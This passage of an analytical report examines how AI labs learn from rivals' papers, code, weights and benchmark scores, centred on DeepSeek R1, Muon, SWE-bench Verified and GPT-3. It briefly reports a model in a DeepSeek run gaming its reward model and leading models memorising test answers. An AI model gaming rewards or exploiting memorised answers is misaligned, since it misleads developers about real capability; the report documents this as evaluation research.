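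This suggests that the most useful part of R1's report was the general approach, which was to take a good base model, give it many questions that software can check, and reward correct answers. The exact formula mattered less, and some groups found faults in it. For example, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves. If only one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87, more than twice the value in the earlier example. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this division. The Allen Institute later adopted that change for Olmo 3, along with several of ByteDance's, so an American lab benefited from the fixes as well as the original method.

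The five efforts aren't fully independent, because some of the same researchers worked on DAPO, VC-PPO and VAPO. The survey takes the scores from each team's own paper. The reinforcement learning replications it covers use models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, so they don't show that another lab could have repeated R1's run on the 671-billion-weight V3 base.

Teams also reproduced the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Two teams using the 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 72.7 and 73.0 on AIME 2024, against DeepSeek's 72.6. But they trained on answers from R1 itself, so their success is better evidence of the value of a teacher model than of how much the report gives away. Zhang and colleagues add that few of the teams that built datasets of R1's answers reported proper checks for leaked test questions.

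### An optimizer that spread without a model

Muon is a training method that spread without needing a released model. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published the code in October 2024 and a post explaining it that December. He had developed it in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible.

Most labs were using AdamW, an optimizer that decides how far to move each weight from that weight's own recent gradients. Muon works on a whole table of weights at once. It writes the averaged gradient table as

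M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths, then sets every strength to one and updates the weights in proportion to UVᵀ. If a small table has strengths of 4 and 0.1 in two directions, an update based directly on the gradient would move the weights 40 times as far in one direction as in the other. Muon moves them equally far in both, so a few strong directions don't crowd out the rest. Computing the exact directions would be slow, so Jordan approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly.

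Jordan's contest models were tiny, so it wasn't clear that Muon would work for large ones. Moonshot tested this in a February 2025 paper, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. It modified Muon to pull the weights slightly toward zero at each step and to scale the updates to the size that AdamW typically produces. In its tests, the modified Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same quality. Matching AdamW's update size also let Moonshot reuse settings from AdamW runs, which may be why K2's learning rate is so close to V3's.

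Moonshot used the Muon optimizer for Kimi K2, and SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026) describes the optimizer as one of the base model's flagship features. A new problem appeared at K2's size, where some attention scores grew so large that they could have disrupted training. Moonshot's K2 report describes the fix, which is to shrink the responsible weights whenever a score exceeds 100.

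Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, the same month Moonshot released K2, and the GLM-4.5 report also names Muon as the optimizer. Zhipu must have begun training before K2 came out, so it can't have learned of the method from that release. Moonshot had published a smaller Muon-trained model in February, but nobody could have worked out the update rule from its weights. Jordan's post, Moonshot's paper and the code gave enough detail for another lab to use Muon.

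### What people know but don't write down

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a similar problem in the early 1970s. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new type of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, and several British laboratories were trying to build one. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reports that none of them succeeded from written accounts alone. Every laboratory that built a working laser had personal contact with people who had already built one, and even that didn't guarantee success. In later work he described a builder who didn't know that certain wires had to be short, which the circuit diagram couldn't show.

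Collins called this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people don't or can't put into words. But some of what R1's first report left out was easy to write down. DeepSeek knew that its limit on probability changes mattered and could have stated it in one line. The fuller version credits a researcher by name with proposing a large value. Unlike the laser builders, Yu's team could also find substitutes for missing details by running an experiment, reading the score and trying again.

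Released code fills much of the remaining gap because it has to specify everything the software does, including settings the developers didn't think to mention. The ByteDance team published its code and data, so the next team could start from 50 points. But code gives little guidance on what to do when a run goes wrong. Yu and colleagues warn that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences during reinforcement learning. They track the length of the answers, the rewards and how varied the model's choices are, and they find that a rising reward on the training questions is often a poor guide to the score on new ones. Interpreting these measurements takes practice, which is hard to get when a run is too expensive to repeat.

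People can carry that experience from one lab to another. Jordan joined OpenAI. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* marks five contributors as having left DeepSeek, including Luo Fuli, who later led Xiaomi's work on language models. But none of the 18 core contributors is marked as having left, so departures from that group can't explain the quick replications of early 2025. The teams behind them may have talked to DeepSeek's staff informally, which the papers wouldn't show.

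### How much is a recipe worth?

A good recipe lets a lab reach the same quality with less compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate how much less, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They use scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adjusted for guessing, and fit the equation

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

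The left side is the log-odds of the score. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%. The period term captures progress that all developers shared, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder covers everything particular to one model. Any of these effects can also be expressed as extra compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.79)

Shared progress between the first and last periods was 0.69, equivalent to 7.5 times the compute. Microsoft was an estimated 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

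Across the whole sample, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explains 14%, while nearly half of the variation is unexplained. The relative importance of these factors changes when Mertens and colleagues track the best models or the smallest capable ones over time.

| Change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
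|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the leading models, the score rose from 30% to 85% while compute grew about 5,000-fold, and the extra compute alone would account for more than the whole gain. Among small models, better methods made it possible to score about 15% with one-fiftieth of the compute. These figures suggest that a good recipe greatly helps a rival that wants a cheap, modest model, but that overtaking the leader mostly requires more chips.

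The result for small models is weaker than it looks. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a larger model. Mertens and colleagues assign it only enough compute to train on about 100 billion tokens, so their figure must leave out the training of the original. Part of the apparent saving is therefore work that Nvidia had already done on the larger model. Microsoft's high figure has a similar explanation, since its small Phi models learned from a lot of text written by larger models. The study counts teacher models as part of a developer's secret sauce, but a rival couldn't get the same benefit just by reading about the method.

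The estimates for the closed labs whose methods rivals would most like to know are too rough to be of much use. The compute figures for many of their models are outsiders' guesses. The margin of error for OpenAI's developer effect runs from a fifth of a small developer's efficiency to more than 500 times it. Leaving out the guessed figures doesn't change the main finding about compute, but it removes many of the most important models. The study also excludes reasoning models, so it doesn't cover the methods in R1's report.

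The equation also can't separate the effect of reports from that of code, weights or new staff, so the 7.5-fold shared gain includes all of them. Compute explains so much of the difference among the top models partly because it varied so much. It can't explain a difference between two labs with the same number of chips, and there the recipe matters a great deal. Moonshot says that K3's new architecture and better training and data recipes made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. That gain is tiny next to a 5,000-fold increase in compute, but a rival with the same chips that could copy all of these improvements would finish a comparable run in 40% of the time it would take with the predecessor's methods.

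## Do published test scores give a rival a target?

The simplest way for a lab to check whether it has successfully copied another lab's recipe is to run a public test on which the original developer has reported a score. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the September post that announced the reasoning model o1, lists scores for o1 of 74.4% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and 90.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. DeepSeek-V3, which came out that December, scored 39.2% and 88.5%. Even without o1's weights, DeepSeek's managers could see from these scores that they were about 35 points behind in competition maths and only about two behind in general knowledge, which is a good reason to fund a maths project first. They also knew roughly what score would mean that they had caught up.

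### Why shared tests speed up a field

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) argues that machine learning has advanced so fast because its researchers share data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on challenges, each with a public dataset, a fixed measure of success and a leaderboard. This lets a researcher repeat another team's experiment within minutes, change something and see at once whether the score improves. If it does, everyone else can start from the improved version. Donoho thinks progress slows sharply when any of the three practices is missing.

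| What researchers share | What is missing | Result | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | A challenge | No agreed task to improve on | Exploratory data analysis |
| Data and a challenge | Code | Nobody can build on the winner's method | The $1 million Netflix prize |
| Code and a challenge | Data | No common dataset | Clinical research on private patient records |

A closed model launched with a list of scores is most like the Netflix prize. Rivals have the test and can see that somebody has a better method, but they don't have the method. By this argument, a score should help more when the developer also publishes the weights, the code or a good report. The ByteDance team behind DAPO had both DeepSeek's algorithm and its AIME score, so when the team's first attempt scored 17 points lower, it had good reason to think something was missing. If it had had only the algorithm,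 it might have assumed its own score was the best the method could do.

Donoho argues from almost 50 years of experience and doesn't measure how much time the three habits save. He also estimates that the world's computing capacity grew perhaps 10,000-fold after smartphones arrived, which would have sped up machine learning under almost any research culture. Psychology gives his argument some support. A large replication effort there found 38% of shared code unusable and reproduced only 31% of workflows, according to *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025). But studying people is slow for other reasons too. And the contest for predicting protein structures had been running for decades before ideas from machine learning produced a jump in its scores, so a field can have a good target for a long time without anyone getting near it.

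### How DeepSeek measured R1 against o1

OpenAI chose AIME to test o1 because leading models already did so well on two older maths tests, MATH and GSM8K, that the scores no longer separated them. On AIME, OpenAI's previous model GPT-4o solved only 9.3% of the problems in one attempt.

Four months later, DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that none of the earlier research methods it reviewed had matched o1's general reasoning. DeepSeek used five of the seven tests in OpenAI's list; the other two involve images, which R1 can't process. It also reported the AIME score of R1-Zero, the preliminary model, in the same two ways as OpenAI, for a single attempt and for the most common of 64 answers. The team tracked R1-Zero's AIME accuracy during training as it rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and described the final score as comparable to that of the September version of o1.

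| Test | o1, September version | R1-Zero | o1, December version | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 94.8 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.3 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.4 | 50.0 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,843 | 1,444 | 2,061 | 2,029 |

R1-Zero was within four points of o1 in maths and science but well behind in programming. R1 then scored 16 points higher than R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench and 585 higher on Codeforces, while its science score fell slightly. A lab that works on its weaknesses would likely show this pattern, which also fits the leaderboard study's finding that developers improve most where they trail. But DeepSeek doesn't say it chose its work this way, and it gives other reasons for the extra training stages, such as making the answers easier to read.

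The scores are a blurry finishing line. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so R1's lead of 0.6 points over o1 is about a fifth of one problem. If the 30 problems are treated as a sample of all the problems the examiners might have set, the standard error of a score p is at most

√(p(1 − p) / 30),

or about 7 points for a score of 80%. The figures for o1 are also uncertain. DeepSeek credits the September version with a Codeforces rating of 1,843, but OpenAI had reported 1,673. DeepSeek also lists the same LiveCodeBench score for both versions of o1, so it may have used one figure twice.

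Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when another program chose from 1,000 answers. A rival that compared its own single-attempt score with the 93% would overestimate the gap between the models by 19 percentage points.

OpenAI didn't write these exams, and DeepSeek could have used them without OpenAI's post. The post added a selection of tests and a set of scores for rivals to match. Donoho's argument, the R1 case and the attempts to replicate R1 don't isolate the time a rival saves by seeing the leader's scores. The four months between o1 and R1 also reflect DeepSeek's work on V3, its earlier research on reinforcement learning and the knowledge that a model like o1 was possible.

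### How a test becomes a training task

A rival can also use a public test as a pattern for its training data. Most of the reasoning tasks DeepSeek used in R1's reinforcement learning have the same format as one of the tests it reported scores on.

| Test | What the model must produce | Similar tasks in R1's training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | A short final answer to a competition problem | 26,000 exam and competition problems with short answers |
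| Codeforces | A program that passes hidden checks | 17,000 programming-contest problems with hidden checks |
| GPQA Diamond | A choice between answers in biology, chemistry or physics | 22,000 multiple-choice questions, 93% of them in those subjects |
| SWE-bench Verified | A repair for a real software bug | 8,000 real bugs with automatic checks |

The resemblance between DeepSeek's training data and the tests OpenAI reported may arise simply because tests and reinforcement-learning tasks both need answers that a program can check. DeepSeek might have collected the same data if OpenAI had never published a score. But a test's exact format can also matter. The ByteDance team converted its maths problems to have whole-number answers, like those in AIME.

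A rival can often reuse the method behind a test. SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, takes a bug that programmers have already fixed, restores the code to its state before the fix, and uses the project's own checks to decide whether a model's repair works. A lab can do the same with thousands of other projects and train on the resulting tasks. DeepSeek had to do more work for contest problems because the contest sites don't publish their checks. It had an older model write programs that generate test cases, used correct solutions to remove invalid cases, and kept the cases that wrong solutions failed.

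R1 improved most over V3 on the formats it had trained on most. Its AIME score doubled, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,134 to 2,029. Its SWE-bench Verified score rose only from 42.0 to 49.2, which DeepSeek attributes to a shortage of software-engineering data in reinforcement learning. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, its score fell from 86.1 to 83.3. A rival that aims only at the leader's published scores may therefore catch up on those tests but stay behind on work they don't cover.

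Labs also use public tests to notice when training goes wrong. In one of DeepSeek's runs, a second model rewarded answers for helpfulness. The rewards kept rising while the Codeforces results got worse, a sign that the model being trained was learning to earn higher rewards without giving better answers.

### What weights add to a score

DeepSeek compares R1 with other models on 21 measures, but gives no score for the December version of o1 on ten of them. It has complete scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-mini. DeepSeek explains that OpenAI's API was hard to reach from mainland China, so it relied on official reports for o1. If OpenAI had released o1's weights, DeepSeek could have run the missing tests itself. The extra scores might not have helped much, since they were mostly for Chinese, instruction-following and general question-answering tests, and DeepSeek already had the maths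 and programming scores it was trying to match.

With the weights, a rival can run the leader's model on its own tests, as Cursor did when it compared base models on its private code. It can also give its own model and the leader's the same instructions, software and number of attempts. These conditions can affect scores considerably. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's score for Kimi K2.5 was about eight points below Moonshot's. The rival can also read everything the model wrote on the problems it got wrong. OpenAI, by contrast, shows customers only a summary of o1's reasoning, and cites competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

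A lab that pays for access can do much of this, if the seller accepts it as a customer and the version it wants is on sale. In September 2024 OpenAI published o1's scores before selling access to the model, so rivals could only run an early version, o1-preview, which solved 44.6% of AIME problems compared with o1's 74.4%. OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview from the API, so nobody outside the company can test it against a newer model, as they could with a model they had downloaded.

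OpenAI has studied its competitors' models without their weights. For an audit of SWE-bench Verified, it had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and one of OpenAI's own models to find out whether they had memorised the test. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem and could change its approach between turns. With the competitors' weights, OpenAI could also have measured the probability each model assigned to each token of the original fix, which might have exposed memorised solutions that the questioning missed. But paid access was enough to find clear cases of memorisation in both competitors' models.

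### What if the target is wrong?

A rival can waste months aiming at a bad test. A published test that has already been checked reduces that risk, and SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented example. OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, kept 500, and published them in August 2024. Competitors benefited from those 5,000 or so reviews for free, and developers soon routinely reported their scores on the test when they launched a model.

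By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the checks required details that a correct repair didn't need. One required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions. In another 26, the checks covered features that the description left out, and the other seven had different faults.

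Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the test. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. But some models did solve such problems, partly because they had seen the answers, OpenAI found. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on memorized release notes for the software. For at least some problems, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. For comparison, the six-point rise in the best score amounts to 30 problems.

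Developers find it difficult to remove test questions from their training data. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its maths data alone because they shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test, but it acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to stop too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI competes with the labs whose scores it discounted, but it had also created the test, and its criticism applied to its own models.

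Even a flawed public test can get many labs working on the same problem, and this benefit largely holds for labs some way behind the leader. An unsolvable problem lowers every honest score alike, so it doesn't change who is ahead. When R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, it still failed well over a hundred sound problems, and a lab in that position could learn a lot from trying to solve them. OpenAI also says that the test gave a strong signal of progress at first. The faults matter much more near the top, where a model can hardly gain another point except by guessing what the checks require or recalling memorised answers. So the test probably kept helping labs catch up after it had stopped being useful to the leaders, though a lab whose model had memorised many answers could have wrongly thought it was catching up.

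OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. The best score on its public portion rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that test as well. The rise could be due to labs concentrating on a useful target, leaked answers, or both. OpenAI now favours tests with privately written tasks, which are harder to memorise. If developers also keep the questions secret, rivals will still see the leader's score but won't be able to measure their own models against it.

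## How much does it help to know that a capability can be reached?

When OpenAI published o1's maths scores in September 2024, rival labs learned how far behind they were and that a language model could solve most of a hard competition paper. Until then, any lab considering funding such a model had to allow for the possibility that no amount of effort would produce one.

### Investing when success is uncertain

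Suppose a project costs 30, and brings in 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 20% chance of success, it earns on average

0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10,

so a sensible manager turns it down. If another lab's demonstration raises the chance to 80%, the same project earns

0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50.

A demonstration that a capability can be reached could greatly raise a lab's estimate of its own chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lab thinks there is a 25% chance that current methods can reach the capability, and an 80% chance that it will find a working method if they can. Its overall chance of success is then 20%. Once somebody else has reached the capability, that estimate rises to 80%. The lab hasn't learned which method works or become any better at research, but its managers now have a good reason to buy chips, hire people and move staff from other projects.

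A demonstration also makes a lab slower to give up. If a lab tries once without a demonstration and fails, its estimate that the capability is reachable should fall from 25% to about 6%, since an attempt at something impossible would also fail. A lab that knows the capability is reachable will respond to the same failure by looking for its own mistake.

Some labs would make the same decision whether or not a capability had been demonstrated. If an attempt costs 30 and success pays 100, a lab with only a 25% chance of finding a working method would still lose 5 on average after the demonstration. A lab with an 80% chance of finding a method for a reachable capability would have gone ahead without the demonstration if it already thought the capability had a 50% chance of being reachable, because it would have expected to earn 10. Demonstrations therefore matter most to labs that have the means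 to build a capability but doubt that it is possible. They can also discourage a rival, because coming second may pay less. If the prize drops to 35, even a lab with an 80% chance of success would lose 2 on average.

### Ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a catalogue of ways in which true information can lead to harm, describes the same effect in more dangerous settings. It defines an idea hazard as a risk that arises from spreading a general idea, even without detailed instructions. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that merely demonstrating that such a bomb is possible can make it more likely that somebody else will build one.

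An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to ideas or data that are already public. Someone looking for a weapon has many options, and learning which ones experts fear most greatly shortens the search. An AI lab also has far more research ideas than it can test. Reinforcement learning was decades old when o1 came out, so rivals benefited from the release partly by learning which of many known ideas deserved a large budget.

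Hiding an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices the secrecy may conclude that the idea is valuable. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers, which kept rivals from copying it but also suggested that it was valuable.

Bostrom also considers a country that can't keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. Inventing new generations faster might not extend its lead, and might only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. A lab that sells its best model may face a similar problem, because it can't hide the model's existence.

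### How much did GPT-3 speed up Google and DeepMind?

In a 2022 Rethink Priorities study, Ben Cottier tried to estimate how much it helps to know that a capability can be reached. He examined nine language models, including GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a May 2020 paper. He also consulted about 30 experts, some of whom had trained large models.

DeepMind finished training Gopher, the first model better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's paper came out, but didn't publish the Gopher paper for another year. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication of GPT-3, 23 months after GPT-3's paper. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average on 14 tests, and researchers had to apply for its weights.

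To judge how much GPT-3 changed, Cottier first estimated when experts would have expected such a model. He combined three rough answers.

| Basis for the estimate | Months after GPT-3's actual publication | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| When the average trend in training compute would reach GPT-3's level | 25 | 30% |
| When that trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's level, since some models run far ahead of it | 2 | 50% |
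| The opinion of one researcher who had trained large models | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17. The average depends heavily on the weights, and swapping the weights of the two trend estimates would raise it to between 15 and 16 months. The 25-month estimate is itself an average of five extrapolations that range from 9 to 75 months. Cottier acknowledges that his interval should probably be wider.

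A model that arrives 11 months early may speed up rivals by less than that, because they may already have had plans that outsiders couldn't see. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He lowered the figure partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. He also noted that interest in such models had been growing since 2018.

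The best evidence about DeepMind comes from Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, and it is mixed. He said that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, well before GPT-3's publication, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". That fits the investment argument, in which a demonstration leads a lab to move resources to a project that some staff already believe in. Irving didn't specify whether the push came from the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge of GPT-3 before its release, and Cottier couldn't separate their effects.

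Cottier also points out that no other developer announced a similar model until a year after GPT-3, which suggests that most of these projects began in response to it. But DeepMind had finished Gopher by then without announcing it, so the gap in announcements is weaker evidence than it seems. The six-month estimate is therefore an informed guess based on a few conversations and some trend lines. It is much more certain that GPT-3 had some effect on DeepMind.

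According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. The study finds no significant effect on these two labs from anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3.

The GPT-3 paper didn't cause much public excitement at first. OpenAI had written it to avoid hype and didn't publish its usual blog post, and for six weeks Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% or 2% of their later peak. Searches rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access to OpenAI's API posted examples of the model writing working software. These examples excited the public, and nobody outside OpenAI needed the weights to produce them. Researchers at DeepMind presumably read the paper in May, however, so search traffic is weak evidence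 of when they changed their minds.

### What knowing doesn't provide

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor that sped up similar projects, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training software. But computing power remained the biggest obstacle, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. He estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81.

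EleutherAI knew GPT-3 was possible and tried to replicate it, but couldn't match it. The cloud company CoreWeave provided free chips, but never enough of them, and EleutherAI ended up with a model of 20 billion weights instead of GPT-3's 175 billion. Sid Black, one of the main developers, put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40–50%. Cottier thought that was optimistic because training at full size would have brought problems the team had never faced.

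Other published information helped EleutherAI in ways that knowing the capability could be reached couldn't. Rethink Priorities estimates that copying GPT-3's published hyperparameters saved the group a month, and that the lack of open-source training code delayed it by two. Meta, which had more staff and money, lost only about two weeks for the same reason. A lab like DeepMind could have chosen its own hyperparameters and written its own code, so knowing that scaling worked was probably worth more to it than having either one published.

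Replication also became cheaper over time. Cottier estimates that the compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. The difference is mostly due to Meta's better chips. A lab that learns early that a capability is possible may therefore benefit from waiting to replicate it, unless it fears losing customers or staff in the meantime.

### From o1 to R1

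OpenAI released o1 without its weights or training recipe, yet several Chinese labs had reasoning models of their own within months.

| Model | Developer | Announced | AIME 2024 score | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 | 74.4 | No |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | 50.0 | Yes |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 79.8 | Yes |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 77.5 | No |

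Moonshot had responded even earlier, while o1 was still new, by updating its chatbot. It launched Kimi Chat Explore, which it said could "think and reflect" on a user's question, as Jiang reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot*. The speed of the response suggests that o1 had changed Moonshot's priorities, or at least how it marketed its chatbot.

The labs knew slightly more than o1's scores. OpenAI disclosed little about the training, but *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* reports that members of its team said they had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. OpenAI also said in its announcement that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. These statements gave rivals a broad approach to try, but not the data, the rewards or the algorithm.

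Knowing that OpenAI's o1 worked still left other labs plenty of room for wrong guesses about how it worked. A lab could have supposed that o1 searched through a tree of possible solutions, as chess programs do, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade every step of the reasoning. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither worked well for it. *KIMI K1.5* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, describes a simpler system that uses neither and relies on long answers and an improved learning algorithm. Both labs had to find out by experiment which approach worked.

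It is only partly clear what these labs knew before o1. DeepSeek's paper on GRPO came out earlier in 2024, so the company was already training models to reason about maths. *KIMI K1.5* says that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results, and DeepSeek says much the same of the methods it reviewed. Both statements suggest that the method looked unproven until o1, but neither establishes that o1 prompted the work. Alibaba disclosed even less, releasing its preview without a technical report.

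DeepSeek and Moonshot published their results on the same day, so neither could have relied on the other's report. Both may have been responding to o1, or they may already have been working in the same direction and hurried because of o1. Labs could also buy access to o1-preview and learn from its answers.

Knowing that a capability can be reached can help a rival quickly when the rival already has nearly everything it needs. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a course lecture, calls R1 a "surprisingly fast" replication. The speed is less surprising because DeepSeek was already building V3 as a general-purpose model and had to add only the much cheaper R1 stage. Matching GPT-3, by contrast, meant paying for a huge pretraining run.

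### What do published weights prove?

By January 2025, o1 had shown that a model could reason at this level. But rivals didn't know how large o1 was or what it cost OpenAI to run, and it might have needed far more chips than most labs could afford. R1 had 671 billion weights and used 37 billion of them per token, and anybody who downloaded it could confirm both figures.

In terms of the investment example, o1 mainly raised the chance of success, while R1 also reduced uncertainty about the cost. Suppose a lab is 80% likely to succeed but thinks the project is equally likely to cost 30 or 150. The average cost is 90, so the project loses 10 on average. If a released model shows that 30 is enough, the project earns 50 on average. A lab can't work out the cost of the research from the size of the finished model, but it can tell that a gigantic model isn't necessary.

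DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. A low price doesn't prove that a model is cheap to run, because the seller may be taking a loss to win customers. With the weights, outsiders can work out the cost for themselves. R1 needs about two operations per active weight for each token, so a million tokens take

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 7.4 × 10¹⁶ operations.

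A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but reaches only a tenth of that in practice would need 740 seconds to run DeepSeek's model on a million tokens. At $2 an hour, that costs about 41 cents. Long texts and idle chips would raise the cost, but DeepSeek's price was at least plausible. A rival could also rent the chips, run the model and measure the cost directly.

Published weights also make test scores easier to check. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it reported that the model scored 44.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 41.7 for GPT-5. Anyone with enough chips could download the model and repeat the test. Customers can test a paid model too, but they can't see whether the seller runs several attempts at each question or replaces the model partway through the test.

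Outsiders can't confirm DeepSeek's reported training cost from V3's weights, which don't record how many tokens the model processed. But the model's size helps them judge the claim. If DeepSeek had pretrained V3 on three times as many tokens as it reported, with the same efficiency, the final run would have cost about $16 million, still far below the $79 million that Stanford's AI Index estimates for GPT-4.

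R1 may have mattered most as an example to labs like DeepSeek. After o1, a small lab could still believe that only OpenAI, with its money and chips, could build a reasoning model. DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips, so R1 gave other labs in that position reason to be more optimistic about their own chances.

### How investors reacted

Labs rarely explain why they changed their plans, but share prices give some indirect evidence of how beliefs changed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the falls in share prices after R1 with those after Kimi K3.

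| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, argues that investors took R1 as news about how cheaply a company could make and run a good model. If labs needed fewer chips than expected, Nvidia would sell fewer. K3 cost customers about half as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much smaller gap than the one between R1 and o1-preview. Investors apparently saw K3 as one more strong competitor, which was bad news for Chinese labs that sold similar models and had few other businesses. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, fell less than 2%.

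DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly from the 24th, after outside analyses and figures on its popularity had circulated. This suggests that investors wanted independent confirmation, which the weights made easier to provide. The app and the paid service also let outsiders test R1, so the delay doesn't show that confirmation required the weights.

Share prices fell almost as soon as Moonshot launched K3, before it had published the weights, which suggests that investors weren't waiting for them. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis could give the model a score at launch. Moonshot had also released several strong open models by then, so investors may have been readier to believe it than they had been to believe DeepSeek. They may also have been reacting partly to Moonshot's promise to release the weights soon.

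None of these falls isolates the effect of a release, because both periods coincided with company earnings reports, and the second also with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore treats the figures as descriptive. Investors also care about profits rather than research plans, so Zhipu's shares could collapse because customers might leave for K3, even if Zhipu's researchers learned nothing from K3 about what was possible.

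Rival labs' behaviour is more direct evidence, though it concerns how they released models more than what they tried to build. *Who Is Moonshot AI* (The Wire China, 2025) reports that Moonshot kept its Kimi models closed until DeepSeek became famous for its cheap open models, and then began publishing its own. Taboga reports that American labs also responded to R1 in part by releasing open-weight models. R1 had shown that a lab could give away its best model and greatly improve its reputation. If that persuaded Moonshot, DeepSeek is partly responsible for the availability of the Kimi model on which Cursor built Composer 2.

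## What happens when only part of a release is published?

Some developers have published a paper without the model's weights, or the weights with few details of the training. What other labs did next gives some idea of how much each part helps a rival catch up. The comparisons are rough, because developers don't choose at random what to publish and the other labs differed in computing power, in earlier work on the same problem and in how much they wanted a copy.

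### A paper without weights: AlphaFold 3

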